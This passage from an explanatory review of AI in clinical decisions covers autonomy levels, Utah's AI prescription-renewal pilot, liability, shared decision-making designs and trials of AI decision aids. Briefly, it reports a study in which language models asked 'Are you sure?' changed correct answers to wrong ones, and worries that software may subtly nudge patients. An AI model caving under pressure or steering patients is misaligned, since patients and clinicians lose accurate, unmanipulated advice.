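Liu and Liu call the line between A1 and A2 the action-enablement boundary. Beyond this boundary, the software prepares something ready to execute, so a person must give explicit, informed authorisation for that case before release. At A1 the doctor writes the order herself and may notice a worrying kidney result as she does so, which she could miss at A2, where she only has to click. If she signs forty drafts at once without opening them, her authorisation is not informed, and the workflow only appears to meet the requirements of A2.

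The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. From A3 onward, the software can act without anyone authorising the particular case at the time. People still decide in advance which drugs and patients the arrangement covers.

A level applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow, not to a product. A program that looks for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, works at A0 if it only displays a risk score, at A1 if it warns a nurse and recommends antibiotics, and at A3 if it orders a blood test by itself. Drafting a prescription for signature is A2, and renewing one without review is A3, even if the same software does both.

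*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* treats clinical risk as partly independent of the software's level of autonomy, because risk also depends on how invasive and reversible a procedure is and how vulnerable the patient is. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional and accept that some tasks may stay at A1 or A2.

Liu and Liu want each delegated task to have an "automation scope of practice", a record of what the software may do and under what conditions. They also want an autonomy safety case, which links that authority to evidence from the particular deployment and states the remaining risks. If the supporting conditions fail, the hospital should withhold, downgrade or suspend the action. For example, it might withhold a prescription renewal when pharmacy records are unavailable, go back to requiring signatures when doctors start to disagree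 with the software more often, and suspend renewals after a serious injury. Liu and Liu tried the scheme on documented systems and hypothetical scenarios. Nobody has yet shown that different hospitals would assign the same levels of autonomy, or that following the scheme makes care safer.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

The best-documented attempt to reach A3 is in Utah, where the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. State and federal laws technically don't allow this, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The state's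 licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, or against the named prescriber merely for relying on it, but injured patients can still sue.

To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records, and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and changes in health. It then approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor. The software may renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, and patients can ask for a doctor at any point.

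The agreement reduces review in three phases. Doctors check renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. After that, they check a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. The pilot would therefore move from A2 to A3 when the second phase begins, with no change to the software. In October 2026, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve every renewal, so the published results come from supervised software.

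Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Out of every 100 requests, doctors therefore wanted more information on six or seven that the software would have renewed. A second doctor reviewed these disagreements and usually agreed with the software, so at least one doctor supported it in 97% of cases. This second review could only raise the figure, because it left out the cases in which the first doctor might have agreed too readily. When the software referred a case on clinical grounds, doctors thought the referral was overly cautious 31% of the time.

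Some disagreement is normal, and according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides, reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other. A more serious limitation is that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and relied on information the software gathered. If the software failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the reviewers might never have known about the stay. The state has started an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit either.

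The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the pilot only after its launch, asked the state to suspend it, arguing that each refill requires reassessment and clinical judgement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) counters that ordinary care often falls short of this standard. Doctors covering for colleagues approve queues of requests with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from dispensing records alone.

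That comparison is fair, but its main weakness, which the memorandum concedes, is that dispensing records don't show failing kidneys, a new pregnancy or a specialist's decision to stop a drug. Such changes matter most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full health record or take a free telehealth appointment, but not turn away those who decline. Requiring one or the other would exclude many people who most need another way to get their tablets, since an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

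In October 2026 Utah let an app from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for eight acne treatments applied to the skin. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then spot-checks at least 10% a month. Each prescription carries a clinician's name although no person writes it, which makes it easy to blame the clinician for a decision they did not control.

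### A Chinese proposal that adds information and liability

Liu and Liu's levels depend mainly on who can authorise an action. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (Zhang, 2026) proposes four levels based on "decisional autonomy" and on how much the software affects the relationship between doctor and patient. The proposal, which is not part of Chinese law, links decision-making authority to the physician's duty to inform and to the division of liability. Zhang does not recognise software as a legal subject, so under the proposal it cannot bear liability.

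Zhang includes the duty to inform because Chinese law already treats a failure to inform as a wrong separate from bad treatment. China's Civil Code requires doctors to explain a patient's condition and care in every case, and to obtain explicit consent for surgery and for special examinations and treatments. Zhang describes a patient whose eyelid drooped after surgeons removed a fatty lump in 1999. The treatment was appropriate, but the court found that the hospital violated the patient's rights by not properly disclosing the risk. By the same reasoning, even if software renews a prescription correctly, the patient might still have a complaint about what she was not told.

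Utah's experience shows why it helps to decide who is liable at the same time as deciding what the software may do. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The state office did not propose deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals until May 2026, four months after the launch.

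Basing the duty to inform patients on how autonomously software acts can neglect how much a decision matters to them. Software acts less autonomously when it recommends removing someone's bladder than when it automatically renews a vitamin prescription, but the recommendation matters far more to the patient. Zhang's second criterion, the effect on the relationship between doctor and patient, could correct for this if it were given enough weight.

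### What makes delegation acceptable?

*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* recommends that hospitals divide a workflow into tasks and require more review when harm could be severe or irreversible, time is short, the evidence is uncertain, or some groups might be treated unfairly. It would leave some high-stakes judgements to physicians. Plausible conditions for delegating an act to software are that the act is reversible, the stakes are low, no difficult value judgement is needed, and the patient has agreed in advance, though each condition has exceptions.

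A doctor can cancel a prescription renewal, but that does not help a patient who has already died from taking the drug. Doctronic's original list included flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats that can itself cause a fatal rhythm in someone whose heart has been damaged, and the state office recommended removing the drug. An implanted defibrillator's shocks cannot be taken back either, but the device would be useless if it waited for a cardiologist's approval, because delay can also cause irreversible harm. The decision should therefore weigh whether someone could notice and correct a mistake in time against what would happen if the software waited. The answer can change for the same patient, since, as *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* points out, an unchanged system can become unsuitable as a patient's condition develops.

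It is also hard to judge from the drug alone whether the stakes are low. Albuterol, a reliever inhaler for asthma, is on Doctronic's list and is fairly safe. But repeated requests for it may be a sign that a patient's asthma is getting dangerously out of control. Software could detect this more reliably than a hurried doctor if its designers had thought to make it count the inhalers.

Contraceptive pills are also on the list, and choosing one involves some of the most personal values in medicine. A woman who has already chosen one may gain little from a doctor's approval of each renewal, apart from safety checks that software could also make. Taking apixaban, which prevents clots, also involves a value judgment, because it lowers the risk of stroke but raises the risk of bleeding. A patient who has begun to fall often may weigh those risks differently than before. Letting software renew a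 prescription is easier to defend when the patient has already decided what matters to them and nothing has happened since to make them reconsider.

A patient's advance agreement is not enough either, because it gives Doctronic permission to renew a prescription but doesn't make the renewal safe. The list also includes donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. A patient taking it who agreed to automatic renewals a year ago may no longer be able to recognise a side effect or ask for a doctor. Another patient may agree only because they have no doctor and are about to run out of tablets.

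### Delegating some cases and not others

A hospital could also delegate only part of a task. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) proposes using defined criteria to decide which radiology cases software handles alone and which go to doctors.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides figures that show how software might act without approval of each case. Its system, Decision2Care, calculates a probability for every option and carries out the most probable action. It diagnosed 546 past emergency admissions with 86.5% accuracy. In the 49.3% of cases where its confidence was highest, its accuracy was 98.5%, which implies about 75% in the others.

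Suppose again that doctors overrule half of all wrong diagnoses and find the right alternative in 80% of those cases. Under the earlier break-even formula, their review of the less certain cases helps unless they also overrule more than about 13% of the correct diagnoses. For the confident cases, the limit is about 0.6%.

That supports reviewing the uncertain half first, but it doesn't yet justify leaving the confident half unreviewed. Decision2Care was confident and wrong in four cases, and one missed emergency could outweigh many needless corrections. Bao and colleagues used old hospital records, so no patient's care depended on the answers. They call for trials with new patients.

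### Is delegating in advance an exercise of agency?

A woman who has taken the same blood pressure tablet for nine years might decide to let software renew it while her readings stay within a certain range, because she would rather spend her appointments talking about her arthritis. She has made this decision for her own reasons, so requiring a doctor to approve every renewal could restrict her agency instead of protecting it. Clinicians delegate in a similar way when they write standing instructions that let nurses give certain drugs.

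The reply is that consenting to a policy is different from judging a case. Suppose that in the eighth month she begins to faint when she stands up, and the software renews her tablets without asking about it. She exercised agency when she chose the policy, but nobody exercised it over that renewal, because neither she nor a doctor had judged that the tablets were right for a woman who faints.

This is true, but it would also count against ordinary prescriptions. A doctor who prescribes a year's supply in January hasn't judged whether the patient should still take it in December. Both arrangements depend on someone noticing when the original reasons no longer apply. In *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat agency as a continuing adjustment of authority and responsibility rather than one-off consent. The woman would need reminders of what she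 had delegated and an easy way to withdraw that permission without losing her supply. Utah's right to ask for a doctor helps only if she realises that fainting is a reason to ask, so the software should ask whether she has fainted and stop if she says yes.

The bus driver could not have delegated his choice of cancer treatment in this way. He had never had to weigh continence against survival, so he had no settled preference to turn into an instruction.

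## How can patient and clinician decide together when software recommends?

A patient like the bus driver, who has no settled preference, needs a consultation in which he can form one. Elwyn's three steps describe such a conversation but don't include a ranking that a program produced before the patient arrived. Several groups have proposed ways to include the software in the conversation, but they differ on how much it should do and when the patient and clinician should see its output.

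### What role should the software have?

The guide by Macri and Roberts gives the software the smallest role, because patient and clinician also decide whether to use AI. The clinician first works through questions about the tool on her own. She then discusses values such as privacy and fairness with the patient, and presents options that include using AI, along with its risks and alternatives. The approach suits tools that a clinician can choose not to use, so it fits the bus driver's hospital less well, where the software had ranked his treatments before anyone met him. Macri and Roberts had not yet tried the guide in practice when they published it.

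*AI-Supported Shared Decision-Making (AI-SDM)* (As'ad, Faran and Joharji, 2025) gives software a role in every stage of the decision. One component predicts outcomes, another retrieves guidelines, and a third extracts facts from the patient's notes. A language model then turns the results into a detailed report for the clinician and a simpler, interactive explanation for the patient. The explanation should tell patients why a result matters for them, because this helps the conversation more than describing how the program calculated it. It should also present several options with the evidence for each.

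When a predicted risk conflicts with a guideline, the software in this design automatically gives more weight to validated risk factors and flags any conflict that remains. Whether a risk is worth taking depends on the patient's goals, so this weighting could hide a value judgement. The clinician should therefore see the conflict before the software resolves it.

Google DeepMind goes further by having software talk to the patient. Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli (2026), in *AI co-clinician*, describe "triadic care", in which AI helps patients under their physician's authority. In simulated video calls, one program talks with the patient while a second monitors whether the first stays within safe clinical limits. Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, compared the system with primary care physicians and other AI systems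 in 120 simulated consultations, with ten junior doctors acting as patients. The system did at least as well as the physicians on 68 of 140 aspects of consultation skill, but the physicians were better overall, especially at spotting warning signs and guiding physical examinations. Shah and colleagues suggest that the safest way to develop such systems is as support for doctor and patient together. The study can't show whether people make choices that suit them after talking to the software, because the doctors playing patients didn't undergo any treatment.

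Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026), in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, leave the software's role open and set five requirements for any consultation that uses it:

- The patient can tell what the software did and whether it changed the proposal.
- The clinician has checked the output against something other than the software, and patient and clinician can both challenge it.
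- The patient has stated their own priorities, and nobody has relied on a program's guess about them.
- Any remaining uncertainty leads to an agreed next step, with a time and a person responsible.
- Someone can later reconstruct the decision and answer for the follow-up.

The bus driver's consultation fails at least the first three. One researcher derived the framework from 21 published sources, and nobody has yet shown that following it improves care. Its advantage is that an observer at a real consultation could check most of the list.

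In *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, Salloch and Eriksen (2024) want patients to do more than state their goals. They think patients can also improve the clinician's reasoning, which they call co-reasoning. They take the ideal of patients as "fellow workers" from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant. Patients don't need medical expertise to do this. If the bus driver had asked why surgery came first for someone like him, the urologist would have had to look for her own reason and might have noticed that she didn't have one.

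Salloch and Eriksen hope such questions would reduce automation bias. They cite research in which people who expected to explain themselves reasoned more carefully. But they report that attempts to make clinicians more accountable have so far done little to reduce this bias. They answer that a conversation puts a different kind of pressure on a doctor than a rule does, which is plausible but needs a trial. They also consider whether co-reasoning asks too much of sick people, and reply that asking someone for their reasons doesn't make them liable for the result.

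### A stroke consultation in seven steps

As'ad and colleagues illustrate their framework with an imagined 82-year-old who has a stroke caused by a blockage in the middle cerebral artery, which supplies much of one side of the brain. Scans show a small area of dead tissue and a larger area that doctors could still save. They could thread a tube through an artery and pull out the clot, a procedure called thrombectomy, or rely on drugs alone. The patient has high blood pressure, mild cognitive impairment and a history of minor strokes, all of which might limit recovery.

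The sequence in the table combines this scenario with Elwyn's conversation and the tests that Di Palma and colleagues propose.

| Step | Clinician | Patient | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish that there is a choice | Names both options and explains why neither is automatic | Says how far they want to take part | Compares the scan and record with guidelines |
| Ask about goals | Asks what a good recovery would look like | Says that independence matters most, and which risks seem too great | Stores the answers |
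| Show the options | Checks that the figures fit this patient | Asks about anything unclear | Estimates the results of each option |
| Reveal the recommendation | Explains its goal and whether she agrees | Compares that goal with their own | Ranks the options |
| Invite disagreement | Says what would change her mind | Raises doubts and missing facts | Recalculates if facts or goals change |
| Decide | Gives her advice and checks understanding | Accepts or refuses | Nothing |
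| Record the reasons | Corrects and signs the note | Confirms their own reasons | Drafts the note |

The scenario is optimistic because a stroke in this artery often leaves the patient unable to speak, and then someone else has to report what the patient would want. Brain tissue also dies during the conversation, so it may have to fit into a few minutes while staff prepare for the procedure.

If the doctor doesn't say at the start that there is a choice, the patient is likely to hear "we need to take out the clot" as a description of what happens next, and the rest of the conversation is informed consent at best. Goals come before figures because they determine which figures the patient needs. If nobody asks about goals, the patient will probably see whichever outcome the software's designers chose. In this scenario that is how well people function after 90 days, but a patient who fears surviving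 with severe disability needs different figures. Software could try to infer the goal from old records, but Di Palma and colleagues argue that as long as the patient can answer a question about their preferences, an inferred preference should only be used to prompt that question.

For the third step, As'ad and colleagues use illustrative figures in which thrombectomy raises the chance of independence from 25% to 50% and carries a 10% risk of a brain haemorrhage that causes symptoms. The doctor could say that out of 100 similar patients, 25 would be independent with drugs alone and 50 with thrombectomy, while the other 50 would not be independent even with it. This is clearer than saying that the procedure doubles the chance of independence, although that is also true. The 10% also needs a comparison, because patients on drugs alone can bleed too, and the procedure adds only the difference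 in risk.

The doctor must also know what the software's numbers mean. Di Palma and colleagues warn that a score of 0.82 is not necessarily an 82% probability. To read it as one, she needs to know which outcome, period and patient group it refers to, and whether past predictions matched what happened. If the underlying trials left out people with cognitive impairment, she should say that this patient's chances may be worse and that nobody knows by how much. Unless she understands and explains the numbers, the patient learns which option is better but not whether the difference is large enough to justify the risk.

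The software then recommends thrombectomy because it gives the best chance of independence, which is also this patient's goal. When the doctor states that goal aloud, a patient who wants something else can notice the mismatch. If the doctor keeps the recommendation to herself, it may still influence how she describes the options, and the patient can't question it.

Inviting disagreement is difficult because the software may change its answer too easily. In the design by As'ad and colleagues, the patient can question the program, which revises its explanation and shows the old and new versions side by side. But Di Palma and colleagues cite a test in which researchers asked ten language models "Are you sure?" without giving new information. The models changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. A new fact, such as that the patient already needed help with dressing before the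 stroke, should change the forecast, and a new goal should change the ranking. Disappointment should change neither, and the doctor can check this by comparing the two versions. If she doesn't invite disagreement, she may mistake the patient's silence for agreement.

In the scenario, the patient chooses thrombectomy. The doctor can ask the patient to explain the plan in their own words, which tests the doctor's explanation more than the patient's memory. They also agree on what would make them reconsider, such as a new scan showing that little tissue is left to save. Unless someone states the decision explicitly, preparations can continue until the procedure begins without anyone having decided to do it.

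As'ad and colleagues propose that the software draft the record. The doctor has to check the draft, because it might contain tidy reasons that the patient never gave. The record should include what the software contributed, why the doctor accepted or rejected it, what the patient cared about, what remains uncertain and who will follow up. Without such a record, if the patient has a haemorrhage, nobody can establish whether the patient knowingly accepted that risk.

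### When should the recommendation appear?

In this sequence the recommendation comes fourth. If it came first, it could anchor later judgements, pulling them towards it. The doctor might look for reasons to agree, and a patient who has just heard that the software recommends thrombectomy might describe goals that fit. If it came last, it might be wasted, because the doctor and patient would already have settled on a plan and wouldn't want to start again. Penda Health moved its software's checks earlier for this reason.

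There is little evidence on whether people decide differently when they see the software's recommendation before making their own judgment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment first and then confirm or change it. They agree with it 96.8% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the people it flags go on to reoffend. Anchoring could explain the high agreement, but so could the extra effort of changing an assessment, or fear of blame if a prisoner rated as safe commits a crime.

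Showing the advice second doesn't solve the problem either. The dermatology physicians always answered before they saw CORA's answer, and they still abandoned correct answers and ignored correct advice. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI helped whether it gave the first or the second opinion. None of these studies tested how the order affects a patient who is choosing a treatment.

Separating the forecasts from the recommendation avoids part of the dilemma. The doctor can show the chances of independence and haemorrhage, which are the software's main contribution, as soon as she knows which outcomes matter. She can hold back the recommendation until she and the patient have each said which way they lean. Safety warnings are an exception. If the record shows that the patient takes a blood thinner, the doctor needs to know at once, even at the risk of anchoring.

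A doctor can't control what the patient hears first if the patient has already discussed the illness with a chatbot. Di Palma and colleagues suggest asking what the patient typed, what the chatbot's full answer was, and which parts the patient found convincing or worrying. The doctor can then keep what is correct, point out any specific mistakes, and make clear that the choice is still open.

### When clinician and software disagree

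Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. The patient has kidney disease and has previously bled from the gut. A well-validated program recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The physician, Dr Parker, would rather monitor the patient closely without treatment, partly because the patient is stable and afraid of blood thinners after a bad experience. Guidelines don't settle the matter. Pozzi and colleagues consider three rules that Parker might follow and find each of them inadequate as a general rule:

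- She could defer to the program, which has compared the patient with many similar ones. But its data may not include what the patient has told her.
- She could overrule it. Laws and guidelines give her that power but hardly say when to use it, and she might reject advice that would have helped.
- She could ask a second physician, as the philosophers Kempt and Nagel proposed in 2022 for disagreements over diagnosis. But treatment for a clot can't wait long, and the colleague might suggest a third plan.

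They suggest that the program's output might instead prompt Parker to reconsider and prescribe a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding. That is a good outcome if a short course suits this patient, but not simply because it is a compromise between two plans. Some choices, such as whether to remove a prostate, also have no middle option.

More generally, Di Palma and colleagues suggest treating the disagreement as a sign that something needs checking. Parker could first find out whether the program had the record of the gut bleed. If it didn't, she can add the fact and run the program again. If it did, her estimate of the chance of another bleed may differ from the program's, and she can look at the evidence or ask a colleague. Or the estimates may match, and the disagreement may be only about whether a bleed would be worse than a growing clot. Neither Parker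 nor the program's designers should settle that question, because the answer depends on which the patient fears more.

If there is no time for these checks, the best guide is any record the hospital has kept of which side was right in past disagreements.

### When the patient disagrees with both

A patient may disagree with both the clinician and the software. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the patient is wrong if the clinician saw the software's ranking before forming a view, because she may only be repeating it. Di Palma and colleagues advise the clinician to find out whether the disagreement concerns facts, values, the use of the patient's data, distrust of automation or the lack of an alternative without AI, since each calls for a different response.

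Facts and values can be hard to tell apart. Suppose the stroke patient refuses thrombectomy because they dread depending on others. They may have misread the figures, since 75 of 100 patients lose their independence without the procedure and only 50 with it. Or the patient may mean that they would rather die than live with severe disability. The figures on independence group death and disability together, so the doctor would need a separate forecast for each before she could say whether refusing serves the patient's goal.

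The patient may also have information that the doctor and the software lack. Salloch and Eriksen discuss programs that predict whether someone will misuse opioids, strong painkillers such as morphine. A high score can lead a doctor to disbelieve a patient in pain and withhold treatment that would help. Patients can be mistaken or dishonest about their drug use, so their account isn't conclusive, but it is still evidence. The doctor should look for the reason behind the score before letting it outweigh that account.

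If a competent patient understands the options and still refuses, the refusal stands, however many others disagree. Patients have less power to demand a treatment than to refuse one. If scans showed no tissue left to save, the doctor could decline to perform a thrombectomy, because it would carry risks and no benefit. She would owe the patient her reasons and, if time allowed, another doctor's opinion.

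### When does a decision count as shared?

A patient and clinician may agree on a treatment that one of them barely tolerates, so Engelsma (2023), in *Sharing a medical decision*, treats sharing as a matter of degree. He looks at the decision separately from the conversation that led to it and proposes six considerations: how highly both parties rank the chosen option, how highly they score it, how similar their scores are, how similar their rankings are, how much they give up in total, and how equally they share that loss.

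Suppose the bus driver and his urologist each score his three options from 1 to 5. A person's concession on an option is the score they gave their favourite minus the score they gave that option. The joint ranking gives an option three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third.

| | Surgery | Radiotherapy | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urologist | 1st, score 5 | 2nd, score 4 | 3rd, score 2 |
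| Bus driver | 3rd, score 1 | 2nd, score 4 | 1st, score 5 |
| Joint ranking points | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Joint score | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Gap between scores | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Gap between ranks | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total concession | 0 + 4 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Gap between concessions | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The options tie on joint ranking, and radiotherapy does best on the other five considerations, so choosing it would be the most shared decision. Engelsma doesn't say how to weight the considerations, but the weights don't affect the result in this example.

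But radiotherapy isn't necessarily the right choice. The measure gives the urologist's disappointment the same weight as the bus driver's, although only he will live with the side effects. If he understands the risks of monitoring and she considers it medically acceptable, he has good reason to insist on monitoring. Engelsma accepts that a highly shared decision can be morally wrong, for instance when it damages the patient's health or is unfair to others. He also thinks that, however good the conversation was, the outcome is paternalistic if a patient who wants a say ends up with the option the patient likes least and the doctor likes most, which in this example would be surgery.

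The bus driver's actual consultation shows the opposite problem. He knew little about the alternatives, so he might have given surgery a 5, and the decision would have counted as highly shared even though nobody had asked what he wanted. Hospitals therefore need to assess both the conversation and the decision. Engelsma found that common questionnaires measure whether the doctor and patient weighed the options and agreed, but not how much each of them liked the result.

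Such a table shouldn't include a row for the software, because the software isn't affected when a patient rejects the option it ranked first. It can still affect the result through the other two rows. If the urologist scored surgery highly because the software ranked it first, her score partly reflects the goal the software's designers chose rather than her own preference.

### Does a third voice crowd out the patient?

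Patients already struggle to be heard by one expert, and software adds another source of confident advice. *A “Third Wheel” Effect in Health Decision Making Involving Artificial Entities* (Triberti, Durosini and Pravettoni, 2020) predicted that the software would harm shared decisions. Decisions could stall if, for example, a program told a patient to stop a drug and the patient couldn't reach a doctor to confirm it. Doctors might fit a vague discomfort into categories that the program accepts, and patients who felt unheard would stop reporting such symptoms. When doctor and program gave different accounts of the illness, patients might not know which had authority. These were predictions from psychology, not findings from clinics that used AI.

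Di Palma and colleagues reply that in a three-way consultation the patient and clinician still do the deliberating, and the software isn't an equal moral partner. The software changes what information they see and how authoritative it looks. Karthikesalingam and colleagues likewise keep their system under the physician's authority. This answers the worry about who is in charge, but the screen can still take up eight of the urologist's twelve minutes even if the software has no authority.

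As'ad and colleagues argue that software can save time by summarising the options, which leaves the clinician free to talk about values. It could, provided that the hospital doesn't use the saved time for more appointments.

Software would still influence decisions about care if clinicians didn't use it, because many people consult chatbots at home. Chung, Xu and Pollack (2026), in *Rethinking Health Agents*, describe a fictional 16-year-old with kidney disease who agrees to a strict low-salt diet without raising any concerns. A chatbot gives his parent meal plans that don't suit the family's budget, its usual food or his school day. By the next visit he has often broken the diet, and the clinic has never seen the chatbot's advice. Chung and colleagues would replace this private advice with one system whose summaries everyone can see, including a note of when the diet is hardest to keep.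 They leave open what the system should do when its suggestions conflict with the clinician's.

A hospital could measure whether the software reduces patients' role in decisions. It could record some consultations with the software and some without, then compare how long patients speak and how often something they say changes the plan.

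## Does AI help patients take part in decisions?

Researchers have proposed many more ways for AI to involve patients than they have tested. *AI and shared decision-making* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 publications. Thirty were conceptual papers, 20 were observational studies that mostly recorded the attitudes of patients and doctors, 18 were reviews and six were plans for later studies. Only the six that reported experiments could have shown how AI affects a decision, and even an experiment may use invented patients.

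Two other publications from 2026 don't fill the gap. Mohammadnejad and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of patient autonomy in *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making* and grouped the findings into seven themes. One concern, highlighted in a summary by the medical site Omnicuris, is that software may subtly nudge patients towards a particular choice. Such themes don't show how often the possible harms occur. *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, 2026) is a viewpoint that draws on 53 sources and a 20-member panel that included patients. It isn't a systematic review and doesn't report how many tools improved real decisions. It warns that patients may mistake a chatbot's confident tone for accuracy.

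"Taking part" in a decision can mean three different things, and separating them makes the few trials easier to interpret. A patient may be informed about the options, be involved in choosing, or end up with the treatment that fits their values. The bus driver could have read an excellent summary of all three treatments and still had the urologist choose for him. He could have discussed the choice with her for an hour using figures that were wrong. Or she could have guessed, without asking him, that incontinence would ruin his working day, and put him on monitoring. He would then have received a treatment that fit his values without being informed or involved.

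### Two trials with knee patients

Knee replacement suits this kind of research because patients with worn joints often have a real choice. Exercise, weight loss or injections may be enough for some, and about one in five people who have the operation see no meaningful improvement and remain dissatisfied.

*Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021) reports an early trial at a clinic in Austin, Texas. The analysis included 129 patients who were considering a knee replacement. All of them received educational material about the options. Half, chosen at random, also answered questions about how much pain relief they wanted, whether they were ready for the recovery period and how much surgical risk they would accept. These patients and their surgeon then received a personal forecast of the operation's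 benefits and risks from a machine-learning model.

Patients given the full aid scored 69 out of 100 for the quality of the decision process, compared with 49 for those given only education. Among patients with the full aid, 12% gave their surgeon less than full marks on CollaboRATE, compared with 47% of the education-only group. CollaboRATE is a short survey about how hard the clinician tried to explain the problem, listen to what mattered to the patient and use that in making the decision.

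In *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 201 patients and followed them for longer.

| Outcome | Full AI aid | Education only |
|---|---|---|
| Decision process score (out of 100) | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| CollaboRATE (out of 27) | 25.6 | 25.0 |
| Decisional conflict (lower is better) | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Regret after 6–9 months (lower is better) | 18.2 | 27.2 |
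| Received the treatment they preferred | 91% | 76% |
| Had the knee replaced | 25% | 15% |
| Knee health after 6–9 months (out of 100) | 69.5 | 47.0 |

The differences in CollaboRATE and in the number of operations could be due to chance. Both groups had very little decisional conflict, which is how unsure and unsupported people feel about a choice.

These results are encouraging about patient involvement, but less clearly so than the phrase "decision quality" suggests. The process score comes from five questions about whether the patient had a choice, how fully the surgeon discussed the pros and cons, and whether anyone asked for the patient's preferences. CollaboRATE measures similar things, and its scores hardly differed between the groups in the second trial. One reason may be that 59% of the patients who received only education already gave full marks, which left little room for improvement.

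Neither trial can show whether the aid left patients better informed. Both groups received the same educational material, and the researchers did not compare what patients knew afterwards.

The figures of 91% and 76% come closest to measuring whether patients' values prevailed, but they only show how many patients received the treatment they said they preferred. That treatment may not have suited what they cared about. For example, a man who wanted surgery because he had misunderstood the risks would count as a success if he had it, but as a failure under value-congruence, the measure that Debrabander and Mertes proposed for Watson.

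The 22-point difference in knee health is surprisingly large. The surgery rate was ten percentage points higher in the AI group, but even if surgery had improved scores by 40 points more than other treatment, that would explain only about four of the 22 points. Patients in the AI group also did about equally well with and without surgery. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that the aid made patients more engaged and more likely to stick to their treatment plans. In the 2021 trial, however, the same product gave patients an advantage of only about five points, so another clinic should reproduce the larger result before anyone relies on it.

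The surgeons knew which patients had the full aid and may have talked to them differently. One of the two surgeons, Kevin Bozic, had helped develop the aid. He had no personal financial interest in it, but his university has a royalty agreement with the company that sells it.

It is also unclear how much the AI contributed. The full aid added both the preference questions and the forecast, and neither trial had a group that received only the questions. Asking people what they want may have accounted for most of the effect, and that can be done on paper. The model was trained on data from more than 700,000 people who had undergone the operation, so the aid gave patients a personal estimate for surgery but only general information about the alternatives.

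The aid did not noticeably lengthen the consultation, which averaged 24 minutes with it and 22.5 without. This addresses surgeons' common objection that such aids take too much time, although the bus driver's urologist had only half as long for a consultation.

Similar tools have had mixed results elsewhere. Jayakumar and colleagues describe two trials in which another team tested an online decision aid combined with an individual report for the surgeon. In the first trial, the combination improved decisions, mainly by increasing patients' knowledge. In the second, it had no clear advantage over usual care in regret, satisfaction or quality of life.

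### Feeling sure without knowing more

A patient can become more confident about a decision without understanding it much better. *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* reports a randomised pilot with people considering a test for inherited cancer risk. Those who used the chatbot averaged 33 out of 100 for decisional conflict, compared with 53 for those who received enhanced usual care, and had less regret. But their knowledge rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale. The pilot was too small to establish an effect, and its designers plan a full trial.

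*Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction* discusses two earlier trials that found the opposite. Women who used web-based aids became better informed and better prepared but had no less decisional conflict than women who received a leaflet. Knowing more about a hard choice may make it clearer why it is hard. Low conflict isn't always a good sign, since the bus driver might have reported almost none after hearing that surgery gave him the best chance.

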